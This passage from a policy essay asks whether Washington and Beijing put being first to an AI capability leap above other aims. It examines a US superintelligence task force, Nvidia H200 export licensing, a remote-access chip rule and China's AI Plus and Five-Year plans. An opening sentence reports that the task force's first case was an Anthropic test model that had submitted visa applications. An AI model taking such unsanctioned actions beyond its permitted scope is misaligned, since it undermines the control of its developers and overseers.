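The task force has acted, though on a small scale. In the week of its first meeting, its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The force also asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity and infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own task force, which will coordinate AI cases across the department and deal with Clayton's group. Attorney General Todd Blanche said in Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) that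 American innovators would continue to drive AI development, which does not suggest a state takeover.

Democrats in Congress criticised the task force. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts said it lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress, and Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey asked whether it would produce real protections or only publicity. Trahan's objection is serious because a body not established by statute relies on other agencies for staff and money, and the next president can abolish it without Congress's approval.

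But the task force does address a real problem. The June order and memorandum had divided work on AI among the National Security Agency, the Treasury, the Pentagon and others, so a laboratory that loses control of a model may not know which office to call. One body with one reporting system could solve that without new money, if laboratories use it.

### First at what

Clayton, the official in charge of AI policy, has said that "the risk of not being first is high", which is close to what a government in a race would believe. But he did not say what the country should be first to do, or why coming second would be so bad. Kupor told CNBC on 12 October that the goal was to make sure "we continue to win, which we are winning", and to do so responsibly (the interview is in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*). Like the "dominance" of Trump's first AI order,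 this goal is about keeping a lead rather than reaching a particular milestone first.

The White House's website offers better support for the claim. The menu on the page for its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the order lists nine "Top Priorities", and the first is "Lead the World in AI", which still uses the old name. The economy, national security and the border all come lower. In the National Security Strategy, by contrast, technology came last among five core interests. A website menu isn't binding, and the order of its items may have no meaning. Still, official lists rarely put AI first, as this one does, even if the goal is to lead in AI rather than to reach a leap.

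The charter is modest evidence against the claim that being first to a leap in AI capability is the government's main geopolitical priority. A task force set up to win a race would presumably look for more chips and electricity, recruit scientists and measure how far China had come. Of the reported topics, only excessive regulation has much to do with speed. The evidence is only modest because a government that wanted to be first would also have to protect its water supply from hackers, and it might give that job to a task force while companies worked on advancing AI. The June memorandum had also already told other agencies to watch foreign AI and help laboratories with security.

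### The laboratories ask for a slower pace

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wanted outside evaluators to work inside the laboratories, companies to coordinate on the speed of progress, and countries to cooperate. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the frontier needed pacing, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", as ANI (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*. Employees of AI companies were also warning that their newest models might soon be too powerful to control.

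Washington did not take up the offer. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), published three days after the essay, describes the industry's warnings as meeting political intransigence. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), published the same day as the PBS piece, found that Congress had no consensus and that President Trump still opposed regulation. Trump said regulation should not stifle AI.

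Trump offered the companies the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which was signed on the day of the renaming order. *'Robust Internal Control'* (NDTV Profit, 2026) lists the six signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. They promised internal controls, outside auditors to assess the safety of their systems, and regular meetings to agree on good practice. The accord is voluntary, and Trump calls it "morally binding". None of its reported terms limits how fast a company may develop its next model.

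The government may hand still more of the work to industry. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton might let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards. American stockbrokers already regulate themselves this way under the supervision of the SEC, which Clayton used to chair. Kupor sounded stricter, saying officials would not "sit around and wait" for companies to vouch for themselves. He suggested that auditors report to company boards while the government keeps the ability to check.

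Amodei returned to the subject on 30 November with a plan for legislation, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) summarises. The plan would let the government block models that fail independent tests, and might also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Anthropic had already delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI now allows some form of embedded evaluators. OpenAI also suggested tracking progress by how well its untuned models predict text.

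Amodei still rejects a full pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He and the White House agree that it matters who is first, but disagree about how much of its lead the country can give up for the sake of safety. In April 2026, The Cipher Brief put the American lead in frontier models at two or three months. If all work on the next model stopped during Amodei's waiting period and China did not wait, a single waiting period could erase the whole lead. The actual loss would be smaller because engineers could keep working with older tools.

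Some members of Congress would go further. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, is Bernie Sanders's partner in the bill to ban superintelligence. A bill from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down their most powerful systems, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Lieu-Moran bill covers only systems that companies offer to others. It would not cover models still inside the laboratory, where a leap would probably appear first.

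### Why Washington refuses

Trump justifies his refusal by insisting that more regulation would hinder the United States in its competition with China, and Kupor argues that if America slowed down, its adversaries would carry on. A government that wants to be first would say this, but so would one that disliked regulation or feared for growth and share prices, because China would be a convenient argument. Companies are also investing so much in AI that a slowdown would hurt the economy even if China had no AI industry.

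A government concerned only with being first could accept rules that would hardly slow a laboratory, but one that dislikes regulation would oppose even those. Such rules are therefore needed to tell the two motives apart. In February 2026, the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to a Utah bill of this kind and called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill, proposed by the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia, would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans, report serious incidents within 15 days and accept lawsuits from whistleblowers, none of which would have delayed a model by much. It passed a House committee without dissent and then died in the state Senate.

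The campaign against state laws also covers much more than frontier models. In December 2025 Trump told the attorney general to form a team whose only task is to challenge state AI laws in court. In July 2026 the FTC sought comment on a policy statement that would override parts of laws such as Colorado's, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Colorado's original act mainly addressed discrimination by automated systems in decisions such as hiring and lending, which has almost nothing to do with who builds the most capable model.

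The White House could reply that one state's law is harmless but fifty different laws would slow everybody down. It has asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", so it does not reject every rule. This is a reasonable defence of the campaign as a whole, but a general dislike of regulation better explains the fight over Colorado's law.

At first glance, the midterm elections of 3 November suggest that Trump may have put the AI lead above his own majority. AI was unpopular and most people wanted stricter rules, but Trump refused them. His party then lost both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters told an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice.

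But Trump had tried to avoid losing votes over AI. He gave the technology a friendlier name, and seven large technology firms had signed a voluntary pledge in March to pay for their data centres' electricity. Voters also had a war with Iran to think about. A president who opposed AI rules only because he disliked regulation could have lost the same votes, and losing a majority in Congress doesn't show how AI ranks against trade or alliances.

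Dislike of regulation therefore explains more of what Washington has done than the wish to be first does, although Trump may well have both motives. They have rarely conflicted, since leaving the companies alone serves both. They do conflict when staying ahead means stopping an American company from selling something, as it can with advanced chips.

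## Advanced chip sales to China

A government whose main priority was being first to a leap in AI capability would try to limit its rival's computing power. It could do little to withhold talent and methods, because researchers change jobs and publish their work. The best AI chips are easier to withhold because only a handful of firms, most of them American, design them. But selling chips to China brings in money and earns goodwill in Beijing, so Washington can't have both the sales and the largest possible lead. Its decisions on these sales since 2022 are therefore the clearest evidence of its priorities.

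### How the controls work

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which chips need an export licence mainly by their "total processing performance" (TPP). This is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs almost 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is almost 16,000. Since 2023, any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more has needed a licence for export to China, as have some less powerful chips. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but more and faster memory.

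A licence requirement can effectively ban sales or barely restrict them, depending on how officials treat applications. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse nearly all applications, while under case-by-case review they can approve as many as they like. The government can therefore change its policy completely while keeping the same technical thresholds for which chips need a licence. The controls also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology, including the H200s that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes for Nvidia.

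For a long time, the controls covered chips but did not clearly cover their remote use. A Chinese company can rent time on chips in a Malaysian data centre, send its data and code over the internet, and get a trained model back without any chip entering China. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that a firm providing computing capacity wasn't exporting anything. After BIS tightened the rules on sales, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) attributes this largely to data centres that served Chinese customers.

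### From the first ban to the H200

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, said the United States had to keep as large a lead as possible in technologies such as advanced chips. On 7 October the administration restricted sales to China of chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and interconnect speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* described one aim of the controls as strangling China's AI and supercomputing industries. The Bureau of Industry and Security said its 2022 and 2023 rules were meant to limit China's ability to buy and make chips critical for military advantage.

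Nvidia easily got around the first limits by selling China versions of its best chips with slower interconnects and the same processing power. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* also criticises the rule because it did not account for developers making up for weaker chips by using more of them, though less efficiently. On 17 October 2023 BIS replaced the interconnect limit with one on performance density, or processing power for a given chip area, and widened the licence requirements to 43 countries, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. Nvidia responded with the H20, which has less than a sixth of the H200's processing power but enough fast memory to run trained models well.

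The Trump administration changed course several times. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence, which stopped sales. In May it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, Biden's last set of controls, which would have limited the number of advanced chips most countries could buy (Mondaq, *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule*). In July it promised to license the H20 after all, and in August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from such sales. In December Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the much more powerful H200.

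A January 2026 BIS rule replaced the presumption of denial for the H200 and AMD's similar MI325X with case-by-case review. The government's share rose to 25%, taken as a tariff. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), the chips pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan so that officials can collect it. Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips stayed off the Chinese market.

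By May 2026, about ten companies had permission to buy Nvidia's H200 chips but none had received any, Reuters reported. On 14 July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The next day, Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that more buyers were getting licences but deliveries remained negligible.

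Kessler's description was soon out of date. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of H200s to China in the three months to late October, about 2.2% of its data-centre revenue, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. On 17 November Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped these shipments. She gave no reason and did not say whether the decision was final, according to a Reuters report relayed by izvestia.kiev.ua's *Nvidia повністю перекриває експорт потужних процесорів штучного інтелекту до Китаю*.

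Two days later Brian Mast, the committee chairman, used a power in export law to publish the licence records (House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026)). Between December 2025 and May 2026 companies had asked to ship 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China, and BIS had approved 879,868, or 26%. These approvals are better evidence of Washington's priorities than Kessler's figures, because they show what it was willing to let China have. Shipments were low partly because Beijing did not let the chips in until the summer.

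Officials did ration the chips. Alibaba got 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 it wanted, but Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD got everything they asked for. The four companies received over 30% of the approved chips, and all are now on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called this "astonishing" in Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. The criticism applies most strongly to Tencent, which had been on the list since January 2025. The Pentagon did not formally relist the other three until June 2026, after BIS had approved their licences.

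### What the sales do to the compute gap

The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* argues that H200 sales help China build better frontier models by giving it high-end chips it would not otherwise have. How much they help depends on how much compute China already has. Suppose American firms have the equivalent of 10 million H200s and Chinese firms have either 1 million or 3 million. These starting stocks are invented. The numbers of chips approved and requested come from the House committee, and the number sold assumes that Nvidia charged $30,000 a chip.

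| H200-class chips added in China | American lead if China starts with 1 million | American lead if China starts with 3 million |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 to 1 | 3.3 to 1 |
| 80,000 (sold in the quarter to October 2026) | 9.3 to 1 | 3.2 to 1 |
| 880,000 (approved) | 5.3 to 1 | 2.6 to 1 |
| 3.4 million (requested) | 2.3 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 |

Sales on the scale of that one quarter would barely change the American lead, but the approved volume would nearly halve it if China starts with a small stock. The lead would shrink almost entirely because China's stock would grow. The approved chips would add less than 9% to the American stock, so even if every one of them had been diverted from American firms' orders, the lead would fall only a little further, from 5.3 to 4.9.

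The table counts every chip as an addition to China's computing power, which probably overstates the effect. A Chinese firm that buys H200s may cancel an order for domestic chips or stop renting computing power in Malaysia. The table also holds the American stock constant, although it is growing quickly and with newer chips. On the other hand, the table doesn't account for the fact that large clusters of identical chips with mature software are worth more for training than the same processing power spread over several kinds of chip.

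If the compute behind the best models grows fourfold a year, roughly its recent pace, multiplying China's stock by 1.88, as in the approved case, would give it about five and a half months of progress. By the same formula, though, a tenfold lead in compute should put American laboratories about 20 months ahead, and The Cipher Brief put the actual lead at two or three months in April 2026. So either China has more compute than the example assumes, or its laboratories get more out of what they have, for instance by distilling American models. Five and a half months is therefore closer to an upper limit than a forecast. But even a third of that gain would matter to a government that cared above all about being first, because the lead is only two or three months.

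### The case for selling

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, gave the main argument for selling when he defended the H20 decision in July 2025. He wanted Chinese developers to buy enough American technology to become addicted to it. Most AI developers write programs for Nvidia's software, and moving those programs to Huawei's chips takes time and money. If Nvidia leaves, Huawei gets the customers, revenue and practice it needs to catch up. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, also argued that giving up the Chinese market would be a disservice to the United States.

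This argument fits the weaker claim that states want to lead in AI, since it measures success by market share. Selling chips could also help the United States in a long race at the frontier. If sales kept China's chip industry small for ten years, the United States might end up further ahead than if it had withheld a few hundred thousand older chips. But dependence gives Washington leverage only if China keeps needing new supplies, because the United States can't take back H200s that are already training models. The strategy also requires China to accept dependence, which Beijing has tried hard to avoid.

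Sales to China have so far added little to the money American firms can spend on better chips. Losing them would cost Nvidia only 2.2% of its data-centre revenue. Selling all the approved chips at $30,000 each would have brought in about $26 billion, only about a quarter of what Nvidia's data-centre business earns in three months. The tariff goes to the Treasury, not to AI laboratories, and gives the government a financial interest in selling more chips to China.

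Finally, the sales helped to ease trade tensions with China. In April 2025, China had begun to require licences for exports of several rare earths, metals used in strong magnets. China refines most of the world's rare earths, so the requirement threatened American makers of cars and weapons. Lutnick said that resuming H20 sales was part of the deal that restarted magnet exports. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the chip controls as leverage in the trade talks.

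If Lutnick and Bessent described the deal accurately, it is direct evidence against the strong claim, because Washington gave up some of its AI lead for the sake of trade. One could argue that the concession also protected the American AI effort, since a country short of magnets can't build data centres or weapons. That would explain a temporary concession under pressure. It explains less well why Trump offered a chip with more than six times the H20's processing power a month after he and Xi had agreed, in October 2025, to ease the dispute over rare earths.

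The reader in the earlier Bayes' rule example put the probability that a government had this priority at 30%, and thought a government without it would sell with probability 0.5. A government with the priority might still sell, because the argument from dependence has some merit, and Washington rationed its older chips and held back the newest. But the concession to trade is hard to explain for such a government, so 0.2 seems a fair estimate of the probability that it would sell. The reader's 30% then falls to 0.06 divided by 0.41, or about 15%. The H20 and H200 decisions should count as little more than one piece of evidence, because the same president made both for largely the same reasons.

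### The case for holding back

Opponents of the sales want to keep the compute gap as wide as possible. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, said that America's most advanced chips "are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced*, 2026). On 12 November, he and the chairmen of the House foreign affairs and intelligence committees asked for four chip bills to be added to the annual defence act (National Herald, *US tightens AI chip curbs to block China’s remote access*). Bills before Congress would let it review licences for China, have the Commerce Department track chips after sale, and press the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on Chinese chipmakers.

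Opposition to chip sales fits the idea of a race to a leap in AI capability better than any of the arguments for selling do. Opponents would accept lower sales and worse relations with Beijing in exchange for a larger lead. But someone who expects no leap could also oppose sales, because AI helps the Chinese armed forces choose targets or break into networks. Moolenaar's phrase "lead in the AI race" doesn't show whether he expects the race to end.

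Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, wants a lead for a different reason. He argues that the United States should build up its technological advantage over China and then use it to prioritize safety, according to GZERO Media's *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan*. If American laboratories were a year ahead, they could spend six months testing a dangerous model and fixing its faults, and still release it first. With a two-month lead they could not, and each would feel pressure to skip the tests. On this view, chip controls give the laboratories more time for safety work, and selling H200s to China reduces that time in exchange for money or a calmer trade relationship.

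The argument depends on the leader using its lead to work on safety. A chip ban doesn't make laboratories slow down, and American companies also race against one another. A lead over China doesn't give a firm room to slow down if its nearest competitor is also American, unless the government makes all of them wait. The Trump administration has opposed even state rules that would barely delay a laboratory. Beijing can't tell what Washington intends to do with a wider gap. It may prepare for the worst, and the gap may then close before anyone has used it for safety.

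Buchanan believes that being ahead matters and wants to organise policy around it, but he does not rank being first above everything, because he wants the lead for the sake of safety. A government that followed him would deliberately use part of its lead on safety, whereas one that feared losing a race to a decisive leap would probably try to keep all of it. The difference would show only once the lead was large enough to give some of it up.

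### The remote-access rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026, BIS released a rule that restricts renting chips as well as selling them. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide if it knows that the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to a company headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The limit also applies to such companies' subsidiaries and to the combined capacity of linked data centres. TechCrunch calculates that this equals about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its 2024 V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia chips with the H100's processing power, about 2.7 times the limit.

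The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. If a data centre begins to serve a Chinese customer above the limit, its owner needs a licence, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Centres that already do so have 90 days from 19 November, when the rule took effect, to get one. Sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences, unless the recipient is an American company or its subsidiary. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says that the rule also formally ends the AI Diffusion Rule, which Washington had left unenforced for 18 months.

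Taken alone, the rule seems to show a government putting its lead first, because it burdens friendly countries and American exporters and came out on the day Trump left for Asia to meet Xi. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. BIS's public statement that others wrote its rule suggests that officials who cared more about the lead had overruled the Commerce Department.

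Press accounts support the idea of a struggle and also show what delayed the rule. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026), Bessent spent months pushing for action, with support from Secretary of State Marco Rubio and trade representative Jamieson Greer. Trump's efforts to win over Xi and advisers sceptical of commercial warfare slowed him, and Chinese firms could go on renting in the meantime. CNN, as relayed by Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China*, reported that the Commerce Department also resisted the rule. McGuire told CNN that the rule was the first good-faith attempt to close loopholes in a year and a half.

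Trump described the dispute as one about how politely to treat China. He told reporters that one view was "you don't want to insult China", the other was to get "down and dirty", and neither was wrong. Yet he told the United Nations in September that whoever wins superintelligence wins. If winning superintelligence were his first priority, he would have found it easy to choose between the two views, and his Treasury secretary would not have needed months to get a decision.

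The loophole was also old. The House had passed a bill to close it on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, and The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access* reported by the end of August that a small group in the administration was working on a rule. Huang had resigned the week before the rule's release, during a controversy over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American authorities suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The affair shook technology shares and put the Commerce Department under pressure from Congress. Officials had begun drafting the rule before any of this, so the scandal better explains the timing of its release than the decision to write it.

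BIS presented the rule as a clarification, saying that the 2023 ban on exporting chips "for an entity" with headquarters in China had always covered rented computing. That is hard to reconcile with its earlier advice, or with its support for a law that would have given it the power to regulate renting. Agencies have a legal reason to claim that they are only clarifying old rules, so the claim is weak evidence of their motives.

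The rule's limits are more informative. It requires licences for the service instead of banning it, and it exempts the recommender systems that choose what social media and online shops show their users. The H200 licences stayed in place, and Nvidia itself stopped the sales, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Washington had approved 75,000 Nvidia chips for Tencent's use, while a foreign data centre would need a licence to rent the company 800. A government with a new overriding aim would have dealt with chip sales and rentals at the same time.

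The rule therefore looks mainly like an attempt to close a known gap once leaving it open had become politically damaging. It is still some evidence for the claim, because Trump accepted a risk to the truce that he had avoided all year. If the probability of issuing such a rule is 0.6 for a government with this priority and 0.4 for one without it, the reader who had reached 15% would go back up to about 20%. Better evidence should follow after 17 February 2027, when the 90 days run out. The change in priorities will look real if BIS refuses most of the applications and withdraws the H200 licences. Generous approvals would repeat the pattern of early 2026.

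### Beijing's limits on foreign chips

China's government has discouraged its companies from buying American AI chips, though a government that wanted above all to be first to a leap would be expected to take every good chip on offer. In July 2025, just after Washington had promised to license Nvidia's H20 chip again, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged security risks in the chip. In September the regulator told large technology firms to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market, the Financial Times reported. Reuters reported in November that Beijing had ordered data centres with state funding to use only domestic AI chips.

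Beijing treated the H200 similarly, letting the first deliveries through to ByteDance and Tencent in August 2026 under import licences that officials grant case by case. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that most of the chips the US allows each company to buy must stay outside the mainland, and that domestic chips had already taken over the Chinese market. Reuters reported that Beijing's motive was to reduce dependence on American technology.

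Chinese companies apparently wanted far more chips than their government let in. Suppliers had asked Washington for permission to ship them 3.4 million chips in six months, worth around $100 billion at $30,000 each. Applicants may have inflated their requests because they expected cuts, but the gap is still large. It suggests that Beijing was willing to slow its own laboratories for the sake of self-reliance, a policy that extends well beyond AI.

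That would be a poor choice for a state that expected a decisive leap within a year or two, because a chip that works today would be more useful than a factory that might make an equivalent in 2030. The choice makes sense for a state that expects a contest of ten or twenty years, since a supplier in a hostile country can cut it off at any time. Nvidia's decision to stop deliveries three months after Beijing had first allowed them partly supports this reasoning. A company that had planned its next model around the H200 would now have trouble getting the chips it needed.

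Beijing may also have given up less speed than it seems. A company that keeps its H200s in Malaysia or Brazil can still train models on them, while data centres at home have to buy from Huawei and other Chinese makers. The import limits protected the domestic chip industry without taking all the foreign compute away from Chinese laboratories. The November rule threatens this arrangement. According to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*, a foreign ministry spokesman called the rule economic coercion and said that China would take necessary measures to protect its interests. China's government evidently cared about access to American compute, even though it had refused to let its firms depend on it at home.

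Beijing's response to the loss of rented chips should help show how it ranks speed against self-reliance. If it opened its own market to the H200, or offered something valuable in trade talks to restart Nvidia's deliveries, that would show that speed matters more to it than its earlier conduct suggests. If it told its firms to make do with domestic chips and accepted weaker models for a few years, that would show that it doesn't see the next few years as decisive.

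## China's AI Plus initiative and its Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030

Beijing's limits on foreign chips suggest that it is preparing for a long contest over AI, but its published plans are better evidence of what it hopes to win. In August 2025 the State Council, China's central government, issued AI Plus, a ten-year policy for spreading AI through the economy and society, which sets out what Beijing wants the technology to do. In March 2026 the National People's Congress adopted a Five-Year Plan that covers subjects from grain to the armed forces, so it shows how AI compares with Beijing's other aims.

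### Six fields and two percentages

In the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), the central government told every province and ministry to combine AI with six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. It set three dates:

- By 2027, more than 70% adoption of new-generation smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own).
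- By 2030, more than 90% adoption, with the "intelligent economy" as a major source of growth.
- By 2035, a full transition to an intelligent economy and society.

It is unclear whether the percentages cover the six fields or the whole economy. Matt Sheehan, in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, writes that he asked several people, some of them Chinese with legal or policy backgrounds, and got different answers. He considers the targets close to impossible and thinks they work mainly as signals to officials.

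The State Council's instructions were broad, calling for farm drones, virtual teachers, AI companions and new research methods in philosophy. It also asked for frontier research on basic theory, new model architectures and more efficient training, and for breakthroughs in very large computing clusters. A laboratory trying to build AGI could use all of this. But the sections on science, models and computing did not mention AGI, a threshold of capability or a rival to beat. The percentage targets are all for adoption, and a country could reach 90% adoption with models that its rival had surpassed years earlier.

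The drafters were still in a hurry. ChinaTalk's *China's New AI Plan* reports that Zhou Hui, a legal scholar who took part, said they had agreed that "a lack of development would be the biggest safety risk". It also reports that AI Plus mentions national security once, in a passage on domestic governance, and never mentions the armed forces, while the American AI Action Plan mentions national security 24 times. Part of the difference is because China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), wrote AI Plus. The army and the foreign ministry surely have AI plans of their own.

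### How the plans bind ministries and provinces

Sheehan describes policies like AI Plus, which is not a law and brought no specific funding, as "call-and-response". The leadership announces a priority, and officials who visibly act on it can expect better evaluations and faster promotion. Companies and investors then follow in the hope of subsidies. After an earlier national AI plan in 2017, a branch of the Beijing police spent 2.75 million yuan on software for tracking people, and a development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan into an AI investment fund.

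Officials responded quickly to AI Plus. In December 2025 the government of Chongqing, a city with the rank of a province, promised to pass 70% adoption in 2026, a year ahead of the national target, and 80% in 2027. In the same month eight central bodies, led by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), drew up MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026). They intend to select 1,000 benchmark companies, according to the translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Ambitious officials were thus competing over how widely their own territory or industry used AI, and nothing in the targets rewarded them for having the most capable model.

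Sheehan doubted that the method would work as well as it had before, because local governments were short of money. Government revenue had fallen from about 25% of GDP in 2015 to a projected 19% in 2025. Private investment in Chinese AI companies had dropped from about $25 billion in 2021 to $8.6 billion in 2024. As a counterargument, he noted that richer places such as Shanghai and Shenzhen could launch the campaign, but on balance he leaned toward the pessimistic view.

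The Five-Year Plan binds officials more tightly. In the *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), the National People's Congress requires ministries and provinces to write work plans that others can assess. Provinces must also clear their own five-year plans with the NDRC. Central government money goes first to the plan's major tasks, and auditors and the Communist Party's discipline inspectors check how officials use it.

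But the congress distinguished between two kinds of task. The government assigns particular authorities responsibility for "binding" targets and for public services, the environment and security. For "anticipatory" targets and industrial development, it only has to create favourable conditions. Eight of the 20 headline indicators are binding: years of schooling, grain capacity, energy capacity and five measures of the environment. None of the 20 is about AI itself. The closest is the share of core digital industries in GDP, which should rise from 10.5% to 12.5%. That target is anticipatory, so provincial governors are less directly responsible for AI than for binding targets such as forest cover.

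### Where AI stands in the Five-Year Plan

AI is nevertheless far more prominent than in the previous plan. In DigiChina's collection of expert comments, *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counted 52 mentions of AI in the new plan, compared with six in the 2021 plan. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society wrote in the same collection that AI had become the organising logic of a broad industrial transformation. AI also comes first in the plan's list of eight frontier research fields, ahead of quantum technology and nuclear fusion.

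The Chinese wording shows which parts of AI the government is most eager about. The congress wants China to 抢占人工智能产业应用制高点, or "seize the commanding heights of AI's industrial application", which is the language of a race to use AI. On general intelligence it wrote only 探索通用人工智能发展路径, "explore development paths for general AI", at the end of a sentence about agents, robots and other kinds of model. For very large computing clusters it used the verb 论证建设, which means studying the case for building something, and it used the same verb for an international research station on the moon. For mobile networks it simply wrote "build" and set a target of 500,000 base stations of the newest type. It set no numerical target for computing power or the ability of models.

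Its strongest language is about chips. The congress called for 超常规措施, "extraordinary measures", to achieve decisive breakthroughs in integrated circuits, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. That list does not include AI models, though a passage on university courses uses similar wording about AI. Better chips would help a laboratory trying to build AGI, but they would also help makers of cars, phones and missiles, and China wanted its own chip industry long before anyone there talked about AGI.

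The entry on brain science fits the idea of a frontier race better. There the congress included the aim 构建类脑通用智能系统, "build brain-inspired general intelligence systems", using the verb "build" rather than "explore". But the aim comes at the end of an entry otherwise about how the brain works and how to treat its diseases, and it has no date or funding amount attached.

The congress explicitly ranked political security, meaning the safety of the regime, the political system and its ideology, first among the parts of national security. Economic development remains the central task of government. In the chapters on foreign affairs, the congress wanted stable relations between major powers, more free-trade agreements and a larger Chinese role in writing international rules, including rules for AI. It did not rank any of these against AI, or AI against unification with Taiwan, which has its own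 chapter. An economic and social plan is also unlikely to disclose secret military research. The phrases "win the strategic initiative" and "fierce international competition", which Chorzempa read as signs of a race, come from the opening chapter's description of China's situation as a whole.

### One term with two meanings

通用人工智能 is the standard Chinese translation of "artificial general intelligence". Its first two characters, 通用, mean "for general use", so the term can also describe any AI that does many different jobs, such as a chatbot that translates, writes code and answers tax questions, even if it does all three worse than a person. English has separate terms for these two ideas, so a translator has to choose between "artificial general intelligence" and "general-purpose AI".

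The choice first mattered politically in April 2023, when the Politburo, the group of about two dozen people who lead the Communist Party, called for the development of 通用人工智能 and an "innovation ecosystem" around it. The top leaders had not used the term before. In a debate ChinaTalk staged in early 2025 between an invented "believer" and "sceptic", the believer points out that AGI was on everyone's mind at the time, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. The sceptic answers that the leaders may have meant little more than systems like ChatGPT.

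A couple of months after the meeting, the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, published an opinion article that referred to the Politburo's statement and explained the term 通用人工智能. The article used the term for systems able to do several kinds of task, in contrast to specialised AI, and said that such systems were still at an early stage. Party media often clarify new slogans for officials in this way, so the article is good evidence of what officials were supposed to understand, but weaker evidence of what the Politburo had discussed.

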